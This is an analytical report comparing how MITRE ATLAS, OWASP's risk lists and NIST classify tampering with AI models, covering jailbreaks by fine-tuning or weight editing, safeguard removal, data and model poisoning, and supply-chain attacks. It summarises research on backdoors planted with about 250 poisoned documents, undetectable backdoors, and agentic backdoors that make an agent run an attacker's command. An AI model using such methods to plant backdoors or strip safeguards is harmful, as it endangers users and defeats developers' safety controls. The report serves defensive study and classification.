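The first entry is LLM Jailbreak (T0054), which MITRE created in October 2023. MITRE now defines "jailbreak" more broadly than usual, as something attackers may achieve through prompts "or by modifying model weights or safety mechanisms". It mentions fine-tuning, direct editing, added adapters and the removal of guardrails, and notes that people share the resulting models on public sites. Among other works, it cites the experiment that used LoRA to undo Llama 2's safety training.

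The passage on weights cites a paper from June 2024, so MITRE must have written the current version then or later. The file dates the latest change to the entry to May 27, 2026. MITRE probably added the clause in the definition along with the longer passage, which would make the clause between about six months and two and a half years old. The entry also cites a paper from January 2026, so MITRE revised at least part of it that year.

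With this clause, T0054 combines a standard exploratory attack with changes to the model itself. Both have the same result, which is a good reason to group them in a catalog of adversary behaviour, but they leave defenders in very different positions. MITRE links the technique to guardrails that screen a model's inputs and outputs, instructions that tell the model what to refuse, safety training, and red-team exercises. It explains how these help against T0054 only in terms of prompts and responses. They would do little against someone who has changed the weights and runs the model without the developer's filters.

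The label Realized has a similar limitation, because it applies to T0054 as a whole. The Storm-2139 group carried out real jailbreaks, but it did so by rewording prompts and did not alter the model. Readers cannot tell from the label alone which of the two methods real attackers have used.

The second entry is Obtain Capabilities: Generative AI (T0016.002), from March 2025. Here the attacker uses the model as a tool against a victim. MITRE describes attackers who obtain generative models to write phishing messages, make deepfakes or produce malicious commands. Some choose "uncensored" models, including ones that other people have fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. MITRE labels the entry Realized and places it under Resource Development, alongside acquiring servers and ordinary hacking software.

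MITRE also labels each technique with the kinds of system it applies to. T0054 has the labels Generative AI and Agentic AI, while T0016.002 has only Enterprise, a label it shares with phishing and stolen accounts. The Enterprise label makes sense if it describes the eventual target, which may be a company that uses no AI. But a reader who filters the catalog for attacks on generative AI will miss T0016.002, which describes models with their safeguards removed as tools for attackers.

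The two entries are not well connected. T0016.002 refers readers to T0054 for ways around a model's restrictions, but discusses uncensored models separately, as if they were not jailbroken, while T0054 counts them as jailbroken. Both cite the same paper on refusals, but T0054 presents it as an example of fine-tuning and T0016.002 as an example of "targeted manipulations". Neither refers to Poison AI Model, although that technique covers any fine-tuning an adversary does to change a model's behaviour. The effects MITRE lists for it are errors on chosen subjects and generally worse performance, so a model that has lost its refusals but otherwise performs as well as before fits the definition better than it fits those effects.

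MITRE also discusses safeguard removal in a mitigation, Generative AI Model Alignment (M0022), which recommends training models to follow human values and safety policies. MITRE warns developers that they can accidentally undo this training by fine-tuning a model further, and advises them to test the model again afterwards. It also recommends M0022 against T0016.002, saying that alignment can help a model resist attempts to remove its safety behaviour. But ordinary safety training offers little such resistance, as the cheap removal of Llama 2's safeguards showed. The file dates the latest change to M0022 to July 31, 2025, but the text cites papers from May and June 2026, so the year should probably be 2026.

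A model can also lack safeguards without anyone having removed them. One MITRE case study describes how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, trained their own models on answers from Anthropic's Claude, obtained through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MITRE says the new models lack Claude's safeguards. It records the copying as model extraction and the missing safeguards, under Impact, as possible harms to users and society. MITRE thus treats the absence of safeguards as a consequence in this case, as the attacker's method in T0054, and as a feature of the attacker's tool in T0016.002.

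### Full access to a model

The entry Full AI Model Access (T0044), from May 2021, describes an adversary who knows a model's architecture and weights completely, but it does not mention changing the weights. According to MITRE, such an adversary may use a copy of the model to craft deceptive inputs and check that they work, offline and without the victim seeing.

MITRE's case study of Google Photos follows the same pattern, in that no step involves altering a model. Researchers from Skyld, a security company, recovered the Android app's models for tasks such as face detection. MITRE lists the later steps as crafting inputs to fool those models, using the inputs to evade or degrade the models, and copying Google's intellectual property.

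T0044 is thus close to an exploratory attack in the Berkeley sense. In NIST's terms, it covers knowledge of a model but not control over it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets both, but ATLAS covers the control only in its entries for what the person does next.

The other three techniques under AI Model Access are querying a model directly, using a product that contains one, and influencing the physical surroundings from which a model gets its data. None covers access to a fine-tuning service, which NIST counts as a form of model control.

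### The four cases in ATLAS

ATLAS usually describes an attack as a series of steps, so most of the cases need more than one entry. The table lists the main ones.

| Case | Main techniques | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Training Data Poisoning (T0020) | Persistence |
| Published model | Poison AI Model (T0018.000) | AI Attack Staging, Persistence |
| | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (T0115.001) | Resource Development |
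| | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (T0010.003) | Initial Access |
| Fine-tuning service | Poison AI Model (T0018.000) | AI Attack Staging, Persistence |
| | LLM Jailbreak (T0054), with some doubt | Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation |
| Downloaded weights | LLM Jailbreak (T0054) | Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation |
| | Generative AI (T0016.002), if the model becomes a tool | Resource Development |

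The *poisoned data* case is again the simplest, and it falls under Training Data Poisoning. That entry dates from May 2021 and has explicitly included data for fine-tuning since its revision in July 2026. MITRE places it under Persistence because the behaviour learned from the bad examples can remain in the model after the examples are gone. If the company took the examples from a public dataset, the entries for publishing a poisoned dataset and for supply-chain compromise also apply.

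There is some overlap with Poison AI Model, which includes training a model on poisoned data. The wording suggests that Poison AI Model applies when the adversary does the training, whereas here the outsider only supplies the examples and the company trains on them. ATLAS also has a gap at the later step, when the outsider sets off a backdoor. MITRE applies Insert Backdoor Trigger (T0043.004) only to predictive AI, so it does not cover a trigger phrase in a prompt to a language model.

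ATLAS handles the *published model* best. It has separate entries for the outsider altering the weights, publishing the model and gaining a foothold when the company adopts it. Another technique, Unsafe AI Artifacts (T0011.000), covers the company loading or using the model and, as worded in July 2026, does not require the attacker to exploit a software flaw. ATLAS also includes a case study, PoisonGPT, of a published model with altered weights. The order of the tactics is only a rough guide to the order of the steps. This outsider has to alter the model before publishing it, but the matrix lists Resource Development, which covers publishing, in the second column and AI Attack Staging, which covers altering the model, in the thirteenth.

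The *fine-tuning service* is the hardest case to classify. The customer changes the model's weights to remove its refusals, which fits MITRE's short definition of a jailbreak. But in the longer passage, changing weights applies to open-source models and to cases where the adversary gains full access to the target. The customer typically has neither, because the provider keeps the weights and runs the training. Poison AI Model fits the act more clearly, since it includes further fine-tuning and does not specify what access the adversary needs. Its tactics fit less well, because the customer may not be preparing an attack on the provider or trying to stay inside the provider's systems.

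These entries also omit the provider's best defences. One mitigation, Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production (M0019), recommends verifying users' identities and monitoring what they ask the model. MITRE links it to newly created accounts and malicious prompts, among other things, but not to LLM Jailbreak or any form of Manipulate AI Model. A provider that looked up either technique would not find the advice to verify its fine-tuning customers' identities.

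The *downloaded weights* case fits the text of LLM Jailbreak exactly, because MITRE names open-source models and includes both fine-tuning and direct editing. ATLAS therefore covers someone who edits the weights by hand, whom NIST's definition of fine-tuning circumvention leaves out. But the tactics again do not fit. MITRE defines Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, and Privilege Escalation as gaining higher permissions on a system or network. A person working at home has no such software to avoid and already has every permission on the machine.

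Resource Development fits better if the person goes on to use the model for phishing or another attack. The removal is then an early step in an operation, and ATLAS can record the later steps and the eventual victim. If the person only wants a model that answers every question, there may be no later steps, and none of the 16 tactics clearly describes their goal.

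## OWASP's scheme, which sorts attacks by risk to whoever builds the application

OWASP writes its risk lists for people who are building an application and have limited time to secure it. These readers want to know what is likely to go wrong and what to do about it, so OWASP ranks ten risks in each list, illustrates each risk with short scenarios and recommends remedies. The entries can overlap, since these readers care much less whether each attack has exactly one place in the list. OWASP describes its list for large language models as "not complete, intentionally".

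There is a good case for this approach. A company about to download a model loses nothing if two entries warn it about the same file, and a perfectly defined category would be of little use to it without advice. But the advice has to be sound, and someone has to decide which attacks count towards each risk before OWASP can rank them.

Three OWASP products cover changes to models. Two are ranked lists, one for machine learning in general and one for applications that use language models. The third, the AI Exchange, is a long, unranked reference work.

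### The Machine Learning Security Top 10

In 2023 OWASP released a draft of its Machine Learning Security Top 10. The lead authors were Shain Singh, Sagar Bhure and Rob van der Veer, with seven other contributors. They wrote mainly for developers, machine learning engineers and application security experts, and wanted industry peers to review the draft. Version 0.3 gives no method for choosing the ten entries.

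Four of the entries matter most for model tampering:

- *Data Poisoning Attack* (ML02): an attacker manipulates the training data to make the model behave in an undesirable way.
- *AI Supply Chain Attacks* (ML06): an attacker modifies or replaces a machine learning library or model that a system uses, or the data that goes with it.
- *Transfer Learning Attack* (ML07): an attacker prepares a model for one purpose, then fine-tunes it for a different one so that it misbehaves.
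- *Model Poisoning* (ML10): an attacker manipulates the model's parameters to make it behave in an undesirable way.

ML10 clearly covers someone who edits weights directly, whom the Berkeley definitions left out. However, its example overlaps with ML02, the entry for data poisoning. In the example, an attacker who wants a bank's cheque reader to mistake a 5 for a 2 can either change the parameters directly or poison the data by altering the training images. The overlap may come from an earlier version, because Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) gives the same two methods for ML10 under its previous name, Neural Net Reprogramming.

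The remedies for ML10 have a similar problem. One is regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. It acts during training, so it does nothing against an attacker who edits the weights afterwards. Another remedy, protecting the parameters with cryptography, would help against that attacker.

ML07 overlaps with the supply-chain entry. In ML07's example, an attacker trains a model on manipulated pictures of faces, and a security firm's face recognition system starts using that model. This is close to the published model case, but ML07's five remedies don't include checking where a pre-trained model came from. They do include using trusted datasets and keeping the training and deployment environments separate.

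OWASP also scores each risk. For detectability, supply-chain attacks (ML06) get 5 ("Easy"), while transfer learning attacks get 1 ("Difficult") because a compromised model's results may look correct. OWASP warns that its scores apply only to its examples, and in the supply-chain example, someone hides malicious code in a software package. This matters because ML06 also covers altered models, which can be much harder to detect than altered code.

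### Poisoning in the LLM Top 10

The OWASP GenAI Security Project produces the Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications, with contributions from hundreds of practitioners. According to ReversingLabs, every edition before 2026 relied on their judgment alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that their vote now has three-quarters of the weight and a record of past incidents has the rest. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in an OWASP release (2026) that the incident record helped to "sharpen how we prioritize risk".

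Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates the first version to May 2023 and the 2025 edition to November 2024. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on August 3, 2026. The two relevant entries have moved each time:

| Edition | Poisoning | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LLM03, Training Data Poisoning | LLM05 |
| 2025 | LLM04, Data and Model Poisoning | LLM03 |
| 2026 | LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 |

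OWASP numbers entries by rank, so the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. "LLM04" meant denial of service in 2023, poisoning in 2025 and supply chain in 2026. An incident recorded under one of these numbers is therefore ambiguous without the year.

The 2023 poisoning entry described the old causative attack. CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* summarizes it as an attacker inserting harmful or misleading data into a training corpus or fine-tuning dataset. The remedies include keeping records of where the data came from and setting strict rules about sources. The 2025 edition broadened this entry to include model poisoning and expanded the supply-chain entry, according to SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions [2026]*.

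The poisoning entry changed mostly in its title. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines only data poisoning, as manipulating the data for pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding (converting text into lists of numbers). It adds that models from shared repositories can carry other risks, but its example is malicious code that runs when someone loads the file. It does not describe attackers editing weights, although its references include PoisonGPT, which used that method.

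Since OWASP puts remedies ahead of tidy categories, the remedies deserve a close look. Most of those in LLM04 are sensible measures for protecting data, such as keeping a history of every change to a dataset. Two are more doubtful:

- LLM04 suggests federated learning as a way to limit the effect of bad data. But OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, warns that federated learning gives poisoners more to attack, because some of the participants may be malicious.
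- LLM04 advises builders to fine-tune models for particular uses but, unlike MITRE, does not tell them to test the model's safeguards again afterwards. A builder who read only LLM04 might weaken those safeguards without noticing.

### Adapters and altered models in the 2025 supply-chain entry

OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* covers altered models in much more detail than the poisoning entry. It describes pre-trained models as "binary black boxes" and warns that examining the file without running it gives little assurance. It includes models that an attacker has made harmful either by poisoning their data or by tampering with their weights directly.

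It also covers LoRA adapters, the small add-on files that change how a model behaves. An attacker can compromise a sound base model with a malicious adapter, either when people merge the adapter into a model on a sharing site or when the software that runs a company's model downloads and applies it. In one scenario, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and tampers with an adapter intended for a model on users' own devices.

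A company that has carefully checked its base model is still exposed to this attack, because that check doesn't cover the adapter. The company would also have to check every adapter and then test it together with the base model.

In another scenario, an attacker fine-tunes a popular open-access model to remove key safety features and perform well on insurance tasks. The attacker also trains it to score highly on safety benchmarks but leaves narrow triggers in it, then publishes it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Victims adopt it because they trust the scores.

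In this scenario, the missing safeguards are a hidden defect in a product, and the victim is a company that believed it was getting a safe model, perhaps to answer questions from its insurance customers. The scenario does not cover someone who openly advertises a model that doesn't refuse requests to people who want one.

OWASP recommends using models only from verifiable sources and checking them with digital signatures and file hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents. These checks would detect a file swapped after its release, but not tampering by the attacker in the insurance scenario, who is the publisher and can sign the file. OWASP also recommends extensive red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because attackers can fine-tune models to pass published benchmarks. Red teaming could well reveal that the refusals are missing, but it might not find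 a narrow trigger.

OWASP acknowledges that LLM03 and LLM04 cover some of the same risks, and says that LLM03 focuses on their supply-chain aspect. But it gives no rule for choosing between the two entries. In one LLM03 scenario, an attacker poisons public datasets to help create a backdoor when others fine-tune models on them, which also fits LLM04's definition of data poisoning. The overlap does little harm to builders, who can follow both sets of advice. It is a bigger problem for the ranking, because practitioners who voted on the two entries may have had some of the same attacks in mind for both.

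### What changed in the 2026 edition

According to Invicti's summary of the 2026 edition, Supply Chain "includes artifact-trust failure" and Data and Model Poisoning "absorbs fine-tuning subversion". The summary does not define either phrase.

According to an SC Media article produced with the OWASP project, LLM supply chains in the 2026 edition include third-party models, training data, adapters and model artifacts. Attackers might poison, tamper with or replace any of these. The supply-chain phrase "artifact-trust failure" therefore probably means that a company relies on one of these files without good evidence that it is safe or genuine. If so, the idea is not new, because the 2025 entry already warned that a model's documentation cannot guarantee its origin.

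"Fine-tuning subversion" could mean that an outsider poisons the examples a company uses for fine-tuning, or that someone uses fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards. The 2025 poisoning entry already covered poisoned fine-tuning data, so "absorbs" suggests that the 2026 entry also covers the removal of safeguards. But "absorbs" could instead mean that OWASP merged a proposed separate entry into this one, in which case either meaning of "fine-tuning subversion" is possible.

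If the 2026 poisoning entry does cover safeguard removal, the insurance scenario now falls under both entries, with LLM05 covering the attacker's fine-tuning and LLM04 covering the company's misplaced trust in the published file. MITRE similarly separates altering a model from getting a victim to use it, but it treats the two as steps in an operation, which OWASP does not.

Both entries fell one place in 2026 because Excessive Agency, the risk of giving a model more power than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Their drop therefore does not show that practitioners worry less about altered models. Supply Chain still ranks immediately above Data and Model Poisoning.

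### The AI Exchange

Rob van der Veer, a lead author on the machine learning list, founded the AI Exchange in 2022. According to OWASP, its author group has more than 70 selected experts, and others can also contribute. Contributors update it continuously and supply material for international standards, including those that support the EU's AI Act. It covers all kinds of AI and is not limited to ten entries.

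According to an older OWASP page, the Exchange organizes threats by attack surface, meaning how and where an attack takes place, rather than by impact. Model theft therefore appears in three places, and model poisoning appears in several.

In its chapter on development, OWASP uses "broad model poisoning" for three kinds of attack. In *data poisoning*, the attacker manipulates training data or the material that a system adds to a prompt. *Development-environment model poisoning* covers changes to the weights, the code or anything else used to make the model, except its data. In *supply-chain model poisoning*, the victim obtains a model that someone has already manipulated. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* adds a fourth kind, *direct runtime model poisoning*, in which the attacker alters a live system's weights or interferes with how it handles inputs and outputs.

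The Exchange still lists "causative attacks", the Berkeley term that NIST dropped, as another name for data poisoning. This fits the 2006 definition when the attacker changes training data, but not when the attacker changes material added to a prompt, because the model learns nothing permanent from a prompt.

Dividing attacks by location helps show who can prevent them. A company that trains its own model can restrict access to the weights and compare their fingerprints before deployment. But as OWASP points out, a company that obtains a model from someone else cannot protect the weights from tampering that happens before the model arrives. Its options include managing its suppliers, comparing the outputs of several models, and treating the model for possible tampering after it arrives.

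One such treatment is to fine-tune the model on clean data to try to overwrite a backdoor. The Exchange describes a version called Selective Amnesia, which can work with as little as 0.1% of the original training data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was about 30 times faster than training from scratch. Results on MNIST are weak evidence that the method would work on language models, and NIST cites research in which backdoors survived further fine-tuning.

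The Exchange is closer to a taxonomy than either Top 10. It sorts model poisoning mainly by where it happens and gives some rules for choosing between similar entries. For example, development-environment poisoning excludes attacks through training data, and a model that a supplier has trained maliciously counts as supply-chain poisoning.

Some entries still overlap. The data poisoning entry includes altering data at a supplier that trains a model on it and then provides the model, which is also supply-chain poisoning. OWASP's products also differ in how they describe transfer learning attacks. In the 2023 list, the attacker does the fine-tuning, while the Exchange uses the term when someone trains a manipulated model further, so the victim may do the fine-tuning.

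### The four cases under the 2026 list

Invicti reports that OWASP's LLM Top 10 now covers models used as components in an application, and that a separate OWASP list covers AI agents. Fine-tuning and tampering attacks are easiest to classify when a company is building such an application and does not want the altered behaviour.

| Case | Closest entry in 2026 | Builder who could use the advice |
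|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning | The company that fine-tunes the model |
| Published model | LLM04, Supply Chain, and probably LLM05 | The company that downloads the model |
| Fine-tuning service | LLM05, if it covers safeguard removal | None in the usual sense, though the provider could act |
| Downloaded weights | LLM05, on the same condition | None, unless someone else adopts the model |

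The *poisoned data* case belongs under LLM05, and also under LLM04 if the bad examples came from an outside supplier. The company holds the data and wants it to be clean, so it can follow OWASP's standard advice, which is to track where the examples came from and look for anomalies.

OWASP's list is most useful for a published model, because OWASP writes for companies like the one that downloads the file. That company can check the source and test the model for its intended use. The 2026 edition, as Invicti quotes it, also tells builders to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. This is close to NIST's advice to treat a model as an untrusted component. It works well if a hidden trigger makes the model try to delete files, since the company can deny it permission. But if the model no longer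 refuses harmful requests, the harm may be in the text it gives users, and limiting its access to files will not help. The company would need to filter the outputs or choose another model.

The *fine-tuning service* fits OWASP's scheme poorly. The customer may be building an application, but is also the one removing the safeguards. The provider wants to prevent this, yet most of the 2025 advice on poisoning assumes that whoever fine-tunes a model wants clean data. LLM03:2025 cites a paper on removing GPT-4's protections through fine-tuning, but none of its scenarios involves a customer who does this through the provider's own service. The Exchange has no clear place for it either, because the customer has not broken into the provider's development environment and typically receives a separate version of the model, leaving the one that other customers use unchanged.

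When someone downloads a model's weights and removes its refusals on purpose, there is no separate application builder to warn. That person may be the only one building anything, and testing the model would only show them whether the removal had worked. The original developer is not building the application that uses the copy. The OWASP AI Exchange has a similar limit. Its entry on stealing a model from a live system excludes publicly available models because "there is no need to steal it", and its entries on model poisoning do not discuss what someone might do with their own copy.

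The case involves an application builder only if the person shares the altered model and a company adopts it without knowing what has changed. The company then faces the supply-chain risk described in LLM04. If the person keeps the model and uses it to write phishing emails, the companies that receive the emails may not use AI at all, and so may have no reason to consult a list of risks to LLM applications.

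## Whether changing a model's weights directly counts as a training attack

All three catalogs list direct changes to a model's weights alongside data poisoning, and NIST treats both as attacks on training. The Berkeley definitions of a causative attack, taken literally, exclude such changes. Much of the disagreement arises because "causative" can mean at least three things.

### Three readings of "causative"

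On the *channel* reading, an attack is causative if it reaches the model through the training data. The wording of the 2006 and 2010 definitions supports this. On the *effect* reading, an attack is causative if it changes what the model has learned. This fits the contrast with exploratory attacks, which leave the learner unchanged. On the *relation* reading, an attack is causative if an outsider corrupts a learner that someone else runs. The Berkeley definitions don't require this, but the attacker and defender are opponents in both the Berkeley game and the group's examples.

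The Berkeley group did not have to choose between these readings, because a spammer who corrupts a company's filter fits each of them. The spammer acts through the mail the filter trains on, changes what the filter has learned, and does not own the filter.

Suppose an intruder breaks into a company's server and overwrites some of the weights in a finished model. The edit is causative on the effect reading, and on the relation reading because the company runs the model. It is not causative on the channel reading, because it involves no training data. The relation reading is harder to apply when an outsider edits a model and then publishes it, since a company becomes a victim only when it adopts the file. If someone edits a downloaded model for their own use, the edit is causative only on the effect reading.

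The looser phrase in the 2006 paper, about an adversary with some control over "the training of the learner", leaves the question open. It covers a dishonest participant in federated learning, whose false updates are part of the training, but does not naturally cover someone who edits the weights after training has ended.

The catalogs therefore classify attacks by their effect when they group edited weights with poisoned data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* similarly groups data poisoning, backdoors and supply-chain attacks as "model-level attacks", which compromise the model itself.

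### The case for one category

Poisoned training and direct editing both change a model's weights, and the altered weights may look much the same either way. Anyone who can submit weights can also train on poisoned data first and submit the result. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that this makes every data poisoning attack a possible model poisoning attack too.

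It is less obvious that the reverse could hold, but Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved a version of it for federated learning. In their setting, each user *n* has a dataset Dₙ and a local model θₙ, and a server maintains a shared model ρ. The system looks for the models that minimise

Loss = Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σ R(ρ, θₙ)

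The first sum measures how badly each local model fits its user's data, and the second penalises local models for differing from the shared one. In each round the server sends out ρ, and every user replies with a gradient, a list of numbers the server uses to adjust ρ. A data poisoner computes the gradient as the protocol requires but from an invented dataset, while a gradient attacker ignores the protocol and sends whatever numbers help the attack.

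The theorem concerns an attacker who wants the shared model to end up at some chosen target. A gradient attack that settles down over time can achieve this if and only if, for any margin of error ε > 0, there is a dataset that would bring the shared model within ε of the target. The proof has two main steps:

1. Replace the stream of false gradients with one fixed, false local model that pulls on the shared model in almost the same way.
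2. Write a large number of random questions and label them with the false model's answers. With enough of these examples, ordinary training reproduces the false model, and the shared model follows.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, with one attacker and ten honest users. The attacker wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack took 2,000 poisoned images, compared with 60,000 honest ones. The poisoned images had pixel values outside the normal range, and a version of the attack that used valid images needed many more.

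The theorem assumes that the step size stays constant and that the loss functions are convex, which means roughly that training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. It also assumes that the system recovers any user's preferred model once that user supplies enough honest data. Linear and logistic regression meet this last condition, but deep neural networks generally do not. Swapping two neurons changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes, so there is no single set of weights to recover. The theorem extends to the last layer of a deep network if the other layers stay fixed.

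The attacker in the theorem also acts during training, and the server combines the attacker's updates with everyone else's. The theorem is good evidence for treating dishonest updates as related to data poisoning, at least in simple models. It does not cover an outsider who edits a finished language model's weights and uploads the file.

### The case for separate categories

The equivalence is about what an attacker could achieve with enough data, and most attackers control only a little. Consider a learner that does nothing but compute an average. It has 990 honest points and 10 poisoned ones, and it accepts only values between 0 and 1. If the honest points average 0.5, the poisoner can do no better than set all ten points to the same extreme, such as 1. The learned average is then

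(990 × 0.5 + 10 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.505

The poisoner would need 990 points, as many as the honest users supplied, to move the average to 0.75, and could not move it above 1 with any number of points. Someone who can edit the stored average can set it to any value in one step.

Without the limit on each point's size, ten points of 650.5 would be enough to bring the average to 7. Similarly, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that in linear regression, one extreme data point can steer the shared model to any target. With many users, the numbers in that point become so large that a basic check for outliers could catch it. The attacker could use points of ordinary size instead, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of users.

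*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of attacker in more realistic federated learning, with thousands of devices or more. A data poisoner only has to feed false data to a device, and the paper estimates that one might control up to 0.1% of devices. A model poisoner has to break into each device's software, so the paper puts the limit at 0.01%. The table gives the shared model's accuracy when the server simply averages all updates. CIFAR10 contains small photographs, and Purchase contains shopping records.

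| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Model poisoning did more damage than data poisoning with a tenth as many devices, partly because a model poisoner can send updates that no data could produce. If part of a model picks the larger of two numbers, for example, the gradient for each number is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but a model poisoner can still send a gradient of 50.

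Farhadkhani and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Shejwalkar and colleagues, who had called gradient attacks unrealistic. The two sets of results are compatible. In the digits experiment, the attacker was one of eleven users, or about 9%, far above the shares in the table.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' main conclusion was that neither attack works well in practice. When the server shrank any update above a certain size, both attacks lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point at these shares. This limit offers the same kind of protection as the rule that every point must lie between 0 and 1. It works whether the attacker corrupted the data or the update, so in federated learning the same defence can be used against both attacks. However, the experiments covered only attacks that lower overall accuracy, not backdoors.

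Concealment is another reason to separate the categories. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly keep a key that shows how to alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. They describe two ways to do this:

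- The company can add a backdoor to any finished classifier, without its training data, by using the mathematics of digital signatures. A bank that can only submit test applications has no practical way to find even one on which the altered model differs from the original. This guarantee does not hold if the bank can inspect the model's internals.
- The company can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers that the program uses. In this case the bank could examine every weight and all the training data and still have no practical way to detect the backdoor.

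The proof for the stronger method assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, as much of cryptography does. It covers only two simple kinds of model, so it does not show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a language model. In the Berkeley formula f = H(X), one method changes the trained model f and the other changes the learning process H. Neither changes the data X, so a bank that filtered the data would not find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an attacker using poisoned data probably could not hide a backdoor this completely, because statistical tests can detect the traces.

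### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

In the averaging example, more honest data would make the ten poisoned points matter even less. Many researchers expected the same of language models, and measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this expectation in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

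The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made little difference. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. If the attack had needed 0.0035% in the larger model too, the attacker would have had to place about 5,400 documents in its training data.

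Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

A likely explanation is that clean documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change what the model has learned to produce after it. In the averaging example, every clean point reduces the effect of the poisoned ones. Barreno and colleagues cite an older theory in which an attacker needs a certain share of the examples. The same contrast may explain why that theory does not rule out these attacks, since it concerns a learner's overall error rate, which a backdoor hardly affects.

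The percentage of poisoned data still matters for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε increased. The loss of quality roughly followed a power law, C × εᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. They did not measure backdoors.

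Later work also shows that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. Souly and colleagues had tested simple behaviours and had not checked whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive a developer's later safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex behaviour, in which an AI agent runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. The backdoor survived further training on clean data. When poison made up 0.1% of the original training text, the largest model tested ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary-looking trigger. But with a rarer trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the figure was 1.4% in a single training run.

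In some experiments, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples matters more than the number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with twice as many of each. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) made an attack stronger by adding clean data. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Clarke and colleagues think the ordinary lists helped the model connect German with the name rather than with the task.

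Broader changes may be harder to preserve. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports an attempt to make models prefer one named thing over another. In the smallest model, the preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the training text was poisoned and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. After fine-tuning on instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their backdoor survived best in the largest model.

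These results weaken one argument for separate categories. An attacker who edits the weights has far more power than one who poisons the data if the aim is to move an average or ruin a model's accuracy. The gap is much smaller for a simple backdoor, since a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough. Planting poisoned data may also be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack that could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, for around $60.

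### Which defences work against which attacks

The other argument for separating direct weight changes from training attacks is that defenders have to look for them in different places. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences against poisoned data by when they apply. Developers can remove suspicious examples before training, limit their influence during training, or examine and repair the finished model. Only examining and repairing the finished model can help against someone who edits the weights after training.

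Filtering has become harder as attackers need fewer documents. If 250 documents are enough, a filter that removes 99% of an attacker's 25,000 documents still fails, because 250 remain. Hu and colleagues make a similar point and add that their most effective poison was ordinary prose, with little to mark it as suspicious. In the experiment with number lists, no list contained any German, and a test model trained only on the poisoned lists would have seemed normal.

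A checksum, or file fingerprint, reliably detects an edit to the weights if the defender has a trustworthy fingerprint of the original. It does not detect poisoned training data, because the developer fingerprints a model that already has the backdoor. The table compares the main defences against three ways of altering a model.

| Defence | Poisoned training data | Weights edited after release | Weights altered by the publisher |
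|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Helps if the filter recognises the poison | No help | No help |
| Checksum or signature on the model file | No help | Detects the edit | No help, since the publisher signs the altered file |
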